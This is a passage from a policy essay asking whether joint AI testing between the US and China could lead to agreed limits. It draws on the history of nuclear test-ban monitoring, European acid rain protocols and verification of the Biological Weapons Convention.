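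The US-China agreement on human control came from leaders and a long diplomatic discussion, and there is no sign that joint testing contributed to it. Lonergan notes that China warned in a 2021 position paper that military uses of AI could lead to miscalculation and escalate conflicts. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its account of the September 2026 meeting, China extended this principle to AI in general. The two governments took all these steps without evaluating a model together.

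Expert advice may have helped. In May 2026, the American security think tank CNAS called military AI the most tractable subject for the two leaders, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation (CNAS, 2026). AsiaOne reports that the unofficial dialogue on AI and nuclear command also informs official discussions. But these experts were thinking about how wars start, and they didn't need test results for a particular model to conclude that a machine shouldn't start one.

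MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each government already favored human control, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. If the Shenzhen agreement works the same way, it isn't a mutual limit. It also restricts how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to make their systems as capable as they like. The agreement shows that rivals can agree on a restraint without joint testing, at least when they give up little by accepting it.

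### How broad the talks should be

MacCarthy and Schonander want US and Chinese government specialists to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of technical risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would leave out export controls, China's access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open models. Neither side would have to trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject the modest constraints on both countries' AI proposed by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, and the agreed red lines proposed by the analyst Paul Triolo. But they accept that the two governments might eventually discuss red lines and release restrictions, once they trust each other a little more.

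In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI to protect its own security, and talks would help both do this better. He considers binding agreements a bonus. He would share techniques that affect both safety and capability if they made a rival's AI much safer and only slightly more capable. For example, a method that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

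Singer would also begin with testing, since tests in both countries are immature and largely unstandardised. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But Singer would not let them share either prompts that extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge that could make a model more dangerous in biology. He and Sheehan reject a deal in which the United States loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a country won't put into a half-hearted concession.

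This advice would close off a route to limits that does not depend on testing. Governments often settle unrelated disputes in one bargain, and China wants chips badly enough that it might accept some limits on AI in exchange. Sheehan's objection is good where safety depends on skill and honest effort, but weaker for a simple rule that others can check, such as a cap on the size of training runs, because a government can obey a cap without believing in it.

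Parallel action works for measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does. If better monitoring costs a country $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of harm at home, for example, the country should adopt it regardless. Now suppose that delaying a model costs each country that does so $10 billion. The delay prevents $6 billion of harm if one country delays, and $12 billion for each country if both do. Neither country gains by delaying alone, but each would gain $2 billion if they agreed to delay together. Sheehan's approach would forgo that gain, and he concedes that the approach may not be enough.

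Xiao's recommendations are similarly narrow, but they give more attention to common rules. She thinks the best chance of early cooperation is on misuse by terrorists and criminals, and suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. On failures of advanced models, she thinks the two countries could converge on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and responsible release practices. She believes the main obstacles are political, because experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings. Her institution, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has also argued for incremental steps rather than sweeping frameworks. It points out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed shared dangers through hotlines, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements.

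The Center for American Progress wanted the September meeting to begin discussing how to slow AI development. It recommended an alert line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing down, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by both presidents about loss of control. The governments created the alert line and promised more talks, neither of which required developers in either country to slow down. They did not announce a shared definition of a security threat, a plan to publish research, or a working group on slowing down.

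A week before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) concluded in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the countries weren't ready to slow down but still had plenty to discuss. This accurately described what the two governments would accept in 2026, but it leaves open whether modest talks help governments move towards limits or let them feel they have done enough. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that working together may create trust. This mechanism differs from functional linkage because trust can grow when technical work goes well, while functional pressure builds when the work is failing.

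### Where the pressure came from

American leaders rejected pressure for limits in 2026. That pressure came from AI companies' employees and executives, outside advocates and alarming incidents. As far as is known, no testing institute told the two governments that it needed a limit to do its work.

Bessent refused a pause because, he said, America couldn't stop when China wouldn't. This is close to the last step of the argument that testing leads to limits, because it could justify seeking a promise from China as well as doing nothing. The Center for American Progress hoped that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. Xi's request for coordination in Shenzhen was too general to test this, since he did not publicly offer to hold back a Chinese model if the United States held back an American one. Trump's objection was broader than Bessent's. He thinks regulation would stifle AI, so he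 may reject a limit even if China would keep it.

The design of the talks has so far kept the question of limits out of the testing work. The United States and China have not tested a model together or compared scores in public, so they have had no shared result to disagree about. As Bessent described it, their November agenda covered testing practices but not regulation, which the Chinese side had also mentioned. It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate. Several advisers openly recommended keeping restrictions out of the talks, but habit and distrust could have produced much the same agenda.

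The Network is therefore better evidence than the US–China dialogue, because its members had worked together for a year before they renamed it and continued to work on common methods afterwards. But most of them were allies, who could do without promises of restraint from one another. If American and Chinese specialists begin to exchange testing practices, that will be the first case to show whether rivals can do so without agreeing on what counts as a dangerous result.

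## Nuclear test monitoring and the treaties that followed

American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions together and compared the results, which the United States and China have not yet done with AI models. This work began in 1958, and treaties limiting nuclear tests followed in 1963, 1974 and 1996. But in all three main episodes, the governments had offered or accepted some restraint before the scientists started, so the treaties are weaker evidence that joint testing leads to limits than their timing suggests.

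| Joint work | Restraint already offered or accepted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Soviet and American offers to suspend testing | A pause of almost three years, then a 1963 ban on all tests except underground ones |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | The aim, stated in the 1963 treaty, of ending all tests | No lasting result until the 1996 treaty, which is still not in force |
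| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | A 150-kiloton limit signed in 1974 | Ratification of that limit in 1990 |

### Offers to stop testing

By the mid-1950s, people in many countries feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man. In August 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for up to two years under certain conditions (*Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, 1957). On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The Soviets had just finished a long series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick.

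The two sides disagreed mainly about what to agree on first. The Americans wanted controls, because they thought a closed society could test in secret. The Soviets wanted a promise to stop testing, because they expected inspectors to spy. Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". As Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

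### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries, four on each side, met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, says the Soviets spent the first two days trying to get the West to agree that testing should stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates insisted on a purely technical meeting, and the Soviets gave way.

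The experts soon agreed that they could detect most explosions in the air or the oceans through sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Deep underground explosions were harder to identify because they produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upward, while in an earthquake it should be downward at some stations. The Western scientists wanted a clear first movement at five stations before they trusted the result, so a network that could identify smaller explosions needed more stations.

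The delegates considered three networks. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

| Proposal | Control posts | Estimated ability to identify underground explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | 5% at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 and 90% at 20 |
| American | About 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| British | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | About 90% at 5 kilotons, few at 1 |

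Both sides accepted the British compromise. It would have put 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. Even with these posts, 20 to 100 events a year might have been either earthquakes or explosions of at least 5 kilotons. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of those events, but the experts did not settle who could send them. The West wanted the data to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviets wanted each nuclear power to have a veto.

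When the scientists chose 5 kilotons, they judged what level of risk was acceptable, a judgement AI institutes now leave to governments. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how James Fisk, head of the Western delegation, suggested a report listing all three networks with their strengths and weaknesses. Yevgeny Fedorov, his Soviet counterpart, would agree only to a report with one network, which committed the governments much more firmly. Fisk spent the next six days trying to learn whether Washington could accept the risk of the British network, but got no assurance.

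### A report that was hard to ignore

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report, and to stop American tests for a year once talks began, provided the Soviets did not resume theirs (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). Jacobson and Stein think the United States had a "special onus" to act because it had proposed the conference and its officials had long argued that the main obstacle to disarmament was the lack of agreement on controls.

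The report also made it harder for American officials to choose a weaker limit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, proposed either a cap on fallout or a ban that would still permit underground tests. An internal paper in the State Department's published records objected that this would seem "an illogical sequel to the Geneva talks". Five years later, the three nuclear powers signed a treaty much like the second option, with underground tests still permitted.

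The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested heavily before the test-ban talks opened on October 31, 1958, and the Soviets continued for a few days afterwards. None of them tested again until September 1961.

Of the three episodes, August 1958 best supports the argument about AI testing, because an agreed technical report led to a limit within weeks. But the experts didn't need a test ban to finish their work, so this was not functional linkage. The American government had given a technical reason for refusing a ban, and its own scientists had just helped remove that reason. Both governments had also already offered to stop testing, and the report made it embarrassing not to.

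### New data and an old disagreement

On January 5, 1959, the American negotiators told the Soviets that the experts had been too optimistic. The 1958 report relied on a single contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test. Data from the later Hardtack II tests, held in Nevada in October 1958, suggested the proposed network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5. Fisk told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, but that more tests might change the estimates again in either direction (US State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*). The American negotiator, James Wadsworth, later wrote that the news "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

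Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, a physicist who wanted a test ban, helped present the theory to the Soviets because he thought it was correct. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

Experts from both sides met again in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows that they split along national lines over the instruments, the statistics and even which stations to count. The two delegations fitted different formulas to the relation between an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude M:

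- American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The formulas give similar magnitudes at 20 kilotons, 4.95 and 5.07, but at 1 kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. This gap mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. By the American estimate, anyone looking for a small secret test would have to rule out about eight times as many earthquakes.

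The political scientist Robert Gilpin wrote in 1962 that the Soviets had used specious arguments to discredit the American data. Barth is less sure, because the records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American scientists had no instructions to emphasise disagreement. The evidence was uncertain enough that each delegation could honestly interpret it differently.

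Later research vindicated some of the Soviet optimism. In 1959 the American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like 5-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was apparent by the early 1970s that the true number was approximately zero. But by then seismologists had a better test, which neither delegation had in 1959. They compared the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, because explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size.

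### The partial ban of 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. It also wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests, and did not accept the number of inspections. The two sides were still bargaining over that number early in 1963, when President John Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three.

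By then, the moratorium had collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with its largest series yet, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought both countries close to nuclear war. Barth credits the crisis with moving them to pursue arms control seriously. Public alarm about fallout was also growing again after the new tests.

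In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which the experts had disagreed about. The treaty does not provide for inspections or control posts, because each country could watch for violations with its own instruments. Nobody built the network that the experts had designed in 1958.

The joint work therefore influenced the 1963 treaty mainly by showing which tests were hard to monitor. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, or about one a week.

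### The Group of Scientific Experts

In March 1976 Sweden proposed international cooperation to monitor a comprehensive test ban, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story*. On July 22 that year, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group was still meeting 15 years later, chaired by Ola Dahlman of Sweden.

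The group practised monitoring a treaty that had not yet been agreed. In 1984 and 1991, its members ran trials in which they exchanged and combined seismic data. A third trial, an experimental global monitoring network with a prototype data centre, began full-scale operation on January 1, 1995, with sixty countries taking part.

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a comprehensive ban in the late 1970s but failed to agree, and the scientists continued their work. In November 1993 the UN General Assembly voted unanimously for negotiations (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). The negotiations that produced the 1996 treaty began in January 1994, more than 17 years after the scientists' group was founded. By then the Cold War was over, and the four largest nuclear powers had all suspended their tests, though France later resumed for a final series. The long delay suggests that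 joint technical work was not enough to create the will for a ban.

The group's work was very useful once governments wanted a treaty. The negotiators of the 1990s could watch a trial network operate while they talked, whereas the 1958 experts had one explosion to learn from and seven weeks to design a network, and diplomats then spent years arguing about whether it would work. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most advanced of the treaty's four monitoring technologies, largely because of the group's work. The other three detect radioactive material, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the oceans. In August 1996 the group offered its network as the basis for the seismic part of the treaty's International Monitoring System.

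### A treaty that is still not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear test explosions of any size. The Geneva conference could adopt it only by consensus, which it failed to reach in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10. President Bill Clinton signed it two weeks later.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on October 13, 1999. Approval required two-thirds of the senators voting. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small or hidden tests, and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. More joint measurement might have answered the first objection but not the second, which concerned what the country would give up even if nobody cheated.

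In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026). But the United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

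A commission in Vienna has been building and running the monitoring system since the 1990s without waiting for the treaty to take effect. In August 2026 the European Union warned that money problems were threatening this work (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). So governments can maintain an elaborate system for monitoring a limit for decades without making the limit legally binding. They have largely kept to the limit anyway. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, most recently in 2017.

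### The joint explosions of 1988

The third episode concerned a limit the two governments had already signed. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons underground. Neither ratified it for 16 years, though van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, say both had observed it since 1977. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and the two countries couldn't agree on how to check.

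The difficulty came partly from geology. Hard rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits seismic waves more efficiently than the softer rock in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give the magnitude of an explosion of Y kilotons as 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y in Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y near Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts allowed for some of this difference, but they disagreed about how much to allow.

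At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site. They carried out the first in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second near Semipalatinsk on September 14. At both sites, each side buried its own equipment near the bomb. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread, and scientists worked out the yield from how quickly the cable shortened. They could compare this direct measurement with estimates from distant seismographs.

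The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. While preparing for the tests, the Americans also saw Soviet yield figures and rock samples from the Soviet site for the first time. After the second explosion, the White House said the experiment had shown that CORRTEX was effective, which should allow the Soviets to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The two countries agreed new verification rules, and the treaty took effect on December 11, 1990.

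The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment's success for the ratification. That is plausible, because the dispute over verification had been delaying ratification. But neither government got the idea of a 150-kiloton limit from the experiment or started observing one because of it. The new rules also came after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test, in October 1990.

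### Will and confidence

Historians disagree about how much poor monitoring held back a comprehensive test ban. Richards and Zavales think that doubts about seismology did much to prevent one in the early 1960s, although the leaders of all three countries apparently wanted it. On this view, better measurement might have made a ban workable much sooner.

Jacobson and Stein put more weight on politics. They find plausible the judgement of Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that "political and military conservatism" on both sides prevented a wider ban. Powerful groups in the Soviet Union didn't want foreigners inspecting their country, and some of the Americans who worried about cheating also wanted to continue testing. The leaders of the American armed forces supported even the partial treaty only on condition that the United States keep up an extensive programme of underground tests.

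Later events support Jacobson and Stein. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. If monitoring had been the main obstacle, a comprehensive ban should have followed within a few years, but governments didn't sign one until 1996. Better data might have made more difference in 1963, when the leaders of all three countries seemed to favour a ban. But Richards and Zavales note that even then a comprehensive treaty appeared to have too little support in Congress, whether or not the two sides could agree on how many inspections to allow.

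Joint measurement seems to have built confidence more than it created the desire for a limit. Confidence still matters, because a government that wants a limit will refuse to sign if it expects its rival to cheat. Van der Vink and Paine say that the negotiations of the 1980s changed attitudes about whether the Soviets were complying, which probably made some American officials more willing to ratify. But data can also reduce confidence, as they did in 1959, when the Hardtack II tests and the theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion gave opponents of a ban new arguments.

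### What reaches other countries

The disputes of 1959 have close parallels in AI testing. Institutes that run the same test can get different scores, just as the two delegations got different magnitudes from the same explosions. The threshold of magnitude 4.75 that both sides accepted in 1960 would have restricted the Soviets much more, because it turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 near Semipalatinsk. A threshold based on one AI benchmark could likewise restrict one country more if its models did unusually well on that benchmark.

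Joint AI testing also differs from the nuclear work in large ways. The nuclear scientists were studying how to detect the explosions that governments were thinking of banning, and in 1958, 1976 and 1988 they knew which limit their work was for. The AI institutes are trying to improve their tests, and their governments haven't proposed a limit for them to help enforce. The Group of Scientific Experts also had time to spend two decades on its network, because explosions didn't become harder to detect every few months, whereas a test of AI hacking can become too easy within months of its completion.

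The most important difference between nuclear tests and AI tests is that a nuclear explosion can be detected from abroad. In February 1962 the United States announced a Soviet underground test in Kazakhstan on the day it happened. Nobody abroad can measure a model's capabilities in this way while it stays inside a company's data centre, so proposals for verifying AI limits rely on finding chips and inspecting data centres.

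Public release is an exception, because any government can download and test a model once its weights are published, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. A ban on publishing models above some threshold could therefore work a little like the 1963 treaty, with each country checking compliance itself, without inspectors. But the nuclear powers responded to that treaty by moving their tests underground, and they kept developing new weapons. Companies barred from publishing their most dangerous models could likewise keep building and using them in private.

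## Acid rain and biological weapons: one case that reached limits and one that was stopped

European governments began measuring air pollution together in 1977 and signed a binding limit on sulphur emissions in 1985. Experts on biological weapons studied ways to check compliance with an existing ban in 1992 and 1993, but the United States rejected the agreement that resulted from their work. Both projects included governments that distrusted one another. The nuclear powers had mostly offered some restraint before their scientists met, but most European governments were unwilling to promise any cut in pollution when they started measuring it. Acid rain is therefore a fairer test than the nuclear cases of whether joint measurement can lead to a limit.

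### Measuring sulphur across the Iron Curtain

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which can drift across several countries before it falls as acid rain. By the 1970s, acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history by nearly 60 people involved in the negotiations and the science, describes a Western study from the early 1970s which found that emissions in some European countries measurably affected the air and rain in others, and that Western Europe could not deal with the problem without the East.

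EMEP, a monitoring programme for Eastern and Western Europe, began in 1977. Its scientists combined measurements of air and rain with emissions data and weather models to calculate how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. People called the resulting tables "blame matrices".

To do this well, EMEP needed to know where in each country the sulphur came from. The Soviet Union refused to provide a map of its emissions, because the map would have shown where its industry was. Soviet scientists instead offered a national total and the amount of sulphur that crossed each stretch of the western border. They calculated these flows with a model they had tested on fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and agreed that the results could be compared with Western ones.

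British officials doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Norway and Sweden replied that several times more sulphur fell on them than they emitted, and EMEP's first results supported them in late 1978. A year later, more than 30 governments from both blocs signed a convention on air pollution but promised only to "endeavour to limit" it. The Nordic countries had asked for firm cuts, but most Western governments refused because they did not believe the East would carry them out. They also deliberately left out any article on protocols, the additional agreements through which members might accept cuts later.

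Lars Björkbom, who later chaired the convention's working group on strategies, thinks most governments chose this subject because it posed little danger to the balance between the blocs. EMEP did its work for eight years without a limit on sulphur, so functional linkage does not explain the limit that followed. Its measurements helped instead by making it hard for a government to deny that its smoke harmed other countries.

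### The 30% cut of 1985

West Germany had opposed a convention but changed its position in 1982, when Germans came to believe that air pollution was killing their own forests. Dieter Jost, one of its negotiators, recalls that articles in news magazines alarmed the public more than the many scientific papers behind them.

In June 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that each member cut its sulphur emissions to 30% below their 1980 level by 1993. According to Jost, officials at a conference in Munich a year later took an afternoon and an evening to convince themselves that this was feasible. Equipment for cleaning power-station smoke removed 80–95% of the sulphur dioxide, so installing it everywhere would cut most countries' total emissions by 30%. The officials based the number on what engineers could do rather than on how much acid lakes could tolerate. American and British delegates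 had objected that there was no scientific case for 30%, and Björkbom concedes that they were right.

Governments signed the protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland did not. Days earlier, the British government had told Parliament that it was aiming for the same 30% cut with a later deadline, the end of the 1990s (Hansard (1985)). That November it listed the 21 signatories, which included the Soviet Union and both German states (Hansard (1985)).

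Accounts of the Soviet decision differ. Valentin Sokolovsky, the Soviet official who chaired the convention's governing body, says his country already planned to cut emissions in its European part by at least 43% as it replaced coal and oil with gas. Björkbom suspects that Moscow saw a chance to divide NATO, because many of the West Germans who worried about forests also opposed the new American missiles in their country. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the Soviet Union could accept the limit without giving up much.

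### From critical loads to national ceilings

Some soils neutralise acid much better than others, so the harm sulphur does depends on where it lands. A flat cut does not reflect this. For the next agreement, negotiators started from the critical load, the amount of pollution an ecosystem can bear. The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) defines it as the exposure below which significant harm does not occur, "according to present knowledge".

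National scientists estimated critical loads for their own ecosystems, and a centre in the Netherlands combined the estimates into a map of Europe divided into squares. Engineers and economists estimated what each further cut would cost in each country. Researchers then put the map, the costs and EMEP's blame matrices into RAINS, a computer model that scientists from East and West had been developing since 1983 at an institute near Vienna. For each square, RAINS added up the sulphur arriving from every country:

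deposition = a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + … + aₙEₙ

Here E₁ is the first country's yearly emissions, and a₁ is how much each tonne adds to deposition in that square. The model searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet the deposition target in every square.

The modellers found that no feasible set of cuts would bring every square below its critical load, so governments still had to choose targets. Each was supposed to set them for its own territory, but some never did, and a strict target in one country could impose heavy costs on others. In 1992 Norway suggested reducing the excess over critical loads by the same percentage everywhere, and negotiators settled on 60%.

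Suppose, with invented figures, that a square receives 2.0 grams of sulphur per square metre a year and has a critical load of 0.5. Closing 60% of the gap gives a target of 2.0 − 0.6 × (2.0 − 0.5), or 1.1 grams, which is still more than twice what the ecosystem can tolerate. Scientists could estimate the critical load, but the 60% was a political choice.

To reach that target, deposition has to fall by 0.9 grams. Suppose every 100,000 tonnes emitted by nearby country A add 0.2 grams, while the same amount from distant country B adds 0.1. Removing a tonne costs €1,500 in A, which has already made the cheapest cuts, and €500 in B. A could meet the target by cutting 450,000 tonnes for €675 million, or B could meet it by cutting 900,000 tonnes for €450 million. The model would assign the cuts to B, even though each tonne from A does twice as much harm. In reality, the cost per tonne rises as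 a country cuts more, and each cut affects many squares, so RAINS spread the cuts among many countries.

Negotiators used the model's answer as a starting point and then bargained. Britain emitted 4,898 thousand tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1980 and 3,780 thousand in 1990. The table compares Britain's emission ceilings, from the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1994), with projections the British government gave Parliament eight months after signing (Hansard, 1995).

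| Year | UK ceiling (thousand tonnes) | Cut from 1980 | Projected emissions (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,449 | 50% | 2,050–2,596 |
| 2005 | 1,470 | 70% | 1,890–2,200 |
| 2010 | 980 | 80% | 1,889–2,332 |

A model that minimises costs is unlikely to produce such round percentages. In December 1993, six months before the signing, Britain had said it was prepared to cut emissions by 70% by 2005 and, in principle, to aim for 80% by 2010 (Hansard (1993)). The British ceilings therefore look at least partly like an offer that the other governments accepted. Some countries evidently accepted smaller cuts than the model had assigned them, because the protocol requires any such country to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations".

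Countries' emission ceilings differed widely because cuts were concentrated where they did the most good for the money. Germany had to cut its emissions by 83% between 1980 and 2000, while Greece could emit about 17% more in 2000 than it had in 1990. Participants estimate that this approach saved several billion euros a year compared with a uniform cut that would have protected ecosystems equally well.

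### Did the protocols cause the cuts?

By 2004 Europe's sulphur emissions had fallen 60% from their 1980 level. Every country that joined the 1985 protocol met its target of a 30% cut, but so did some that had stayed out. Britain, which had not joined, expected to reach the target by the end of 1993, the protocol's deadline. The United States signed neither sulphur protocol. Its own 1990 law aimed to bring emissions 40% below their 1980 level, and in 1994 it argued that this law gave enough protection, according to Down To Earth's *Ban on brimstone* (1994).

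Björkbom attributes much of the decline to other causes. Many countries had decided to switch to nuclear power or gas long before the convention, and communist industries shrank after 1989. Britain's resistance to further cuts faded once the government had defeated the coal miners' union and could deregulate the energy industry.

The 1994 protocol also included some cuts that had already happened. Russia's ceiling for 2000 was 4,440 thousand tonnes, which was 38% below its 1980 emissions, but its emissions had already fallen to 4,460 thousand tonnes by 1990.

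The British projections put emissions in 2010 at about twice the ceiling. This is evidence on the other side, since Britain seemed to have promised much more than it expected to do anyway. But by July 1996 the government thought it would meet its targets for 2000 and 2005 without additional measures (Hansard, 1996). By the end of 1998, emissions were 67% below their 1980 level, according to Defra, the British environment ministry. That left them at about 1.6 million tonnes, less than the lowest projection for 2010.

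The 1994 protocol had entered into force only that August. Ministers may have pushed power stations to clean up because their governments had signed it, but changes in the energy industry probably did more to cut emissions. The protocols probably made some cuts deeper or more secure, and governments probably agreed to them largely because they already expected to make most of the cuts.

### Twenty-one ways to check a ban

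The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that members comply. In September 1991 its members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible checks "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group's *Report* (Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, 1993) covers four sessions in Geneva and 21 measures.

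Inspectors could carry out 12 of the measures on the group's first list without entering a site. These included studying scientific publications, comparing countries' declarations and using satellites. The other nine required access to the site, and included interviewing staff, taking samples, medically examining workers and installing permanent monitors.

The experts found that no single measure could reliably distinguish a weapons programme from permitted work, since a laboratory may legitimately grow dangerous microbes to develop a vaccine. They also examined five combinations of measures, including one that used declarations, shared information, satellite images and visual inspections. Combining measures could help, but some weaknesses remained and others got worse.

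The Netherlands and Canada had also carried out a trial inspection of a large vaccine facility, and Britain had done the same at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. They reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. The group as a whole left the protection of such secrets for "further consideration at a later stage".

An American delegation took part in VEREX, which adopted its report by consensus (FAS 1993). A majority of the convention's members then asked for a special conference to consider the report (BWC Special Conference). At that conference in 1994, the European Union called the findings an "excellent foundation" for work on verification (BWC Special Conference). Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995.

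Joint technical work did lead to the next negotiation in this case, much as the argument about AI testing predicts. But governments had planned for that when they created VEREX, by giving a majority of members the right to call a conference. They had also accepted the ban two decades earlier, so the experts were studying how to enforce an existing limit.

### The American rejection

By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned years of disputed drafts into a 218-page compromise. Under it, countries would have declared some of their facilities, received visits and accepted investigations of suspected violations. More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries were ready to base a final agreement on the text. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no amount of redrafting would help (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

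Mahley argued that the checks would catch very little. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can visit them all regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do some weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Countries would declare an almost random selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to cheat.

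A hypothetical example shows how weak such a system could be. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them at random and receives 50 visits a year. A secret weapons laboratory among the 10,000 would have a 0.5% chance of a visit each year, and about a 5% chance over ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰). Even if inspectors visited the laboratory, they might not notice anything. This leaves out investigations of suspected violations, which inspectors could have aimed at particular sites. Mahley's objection is therefore much stronger against routine visits than against the whole draft.

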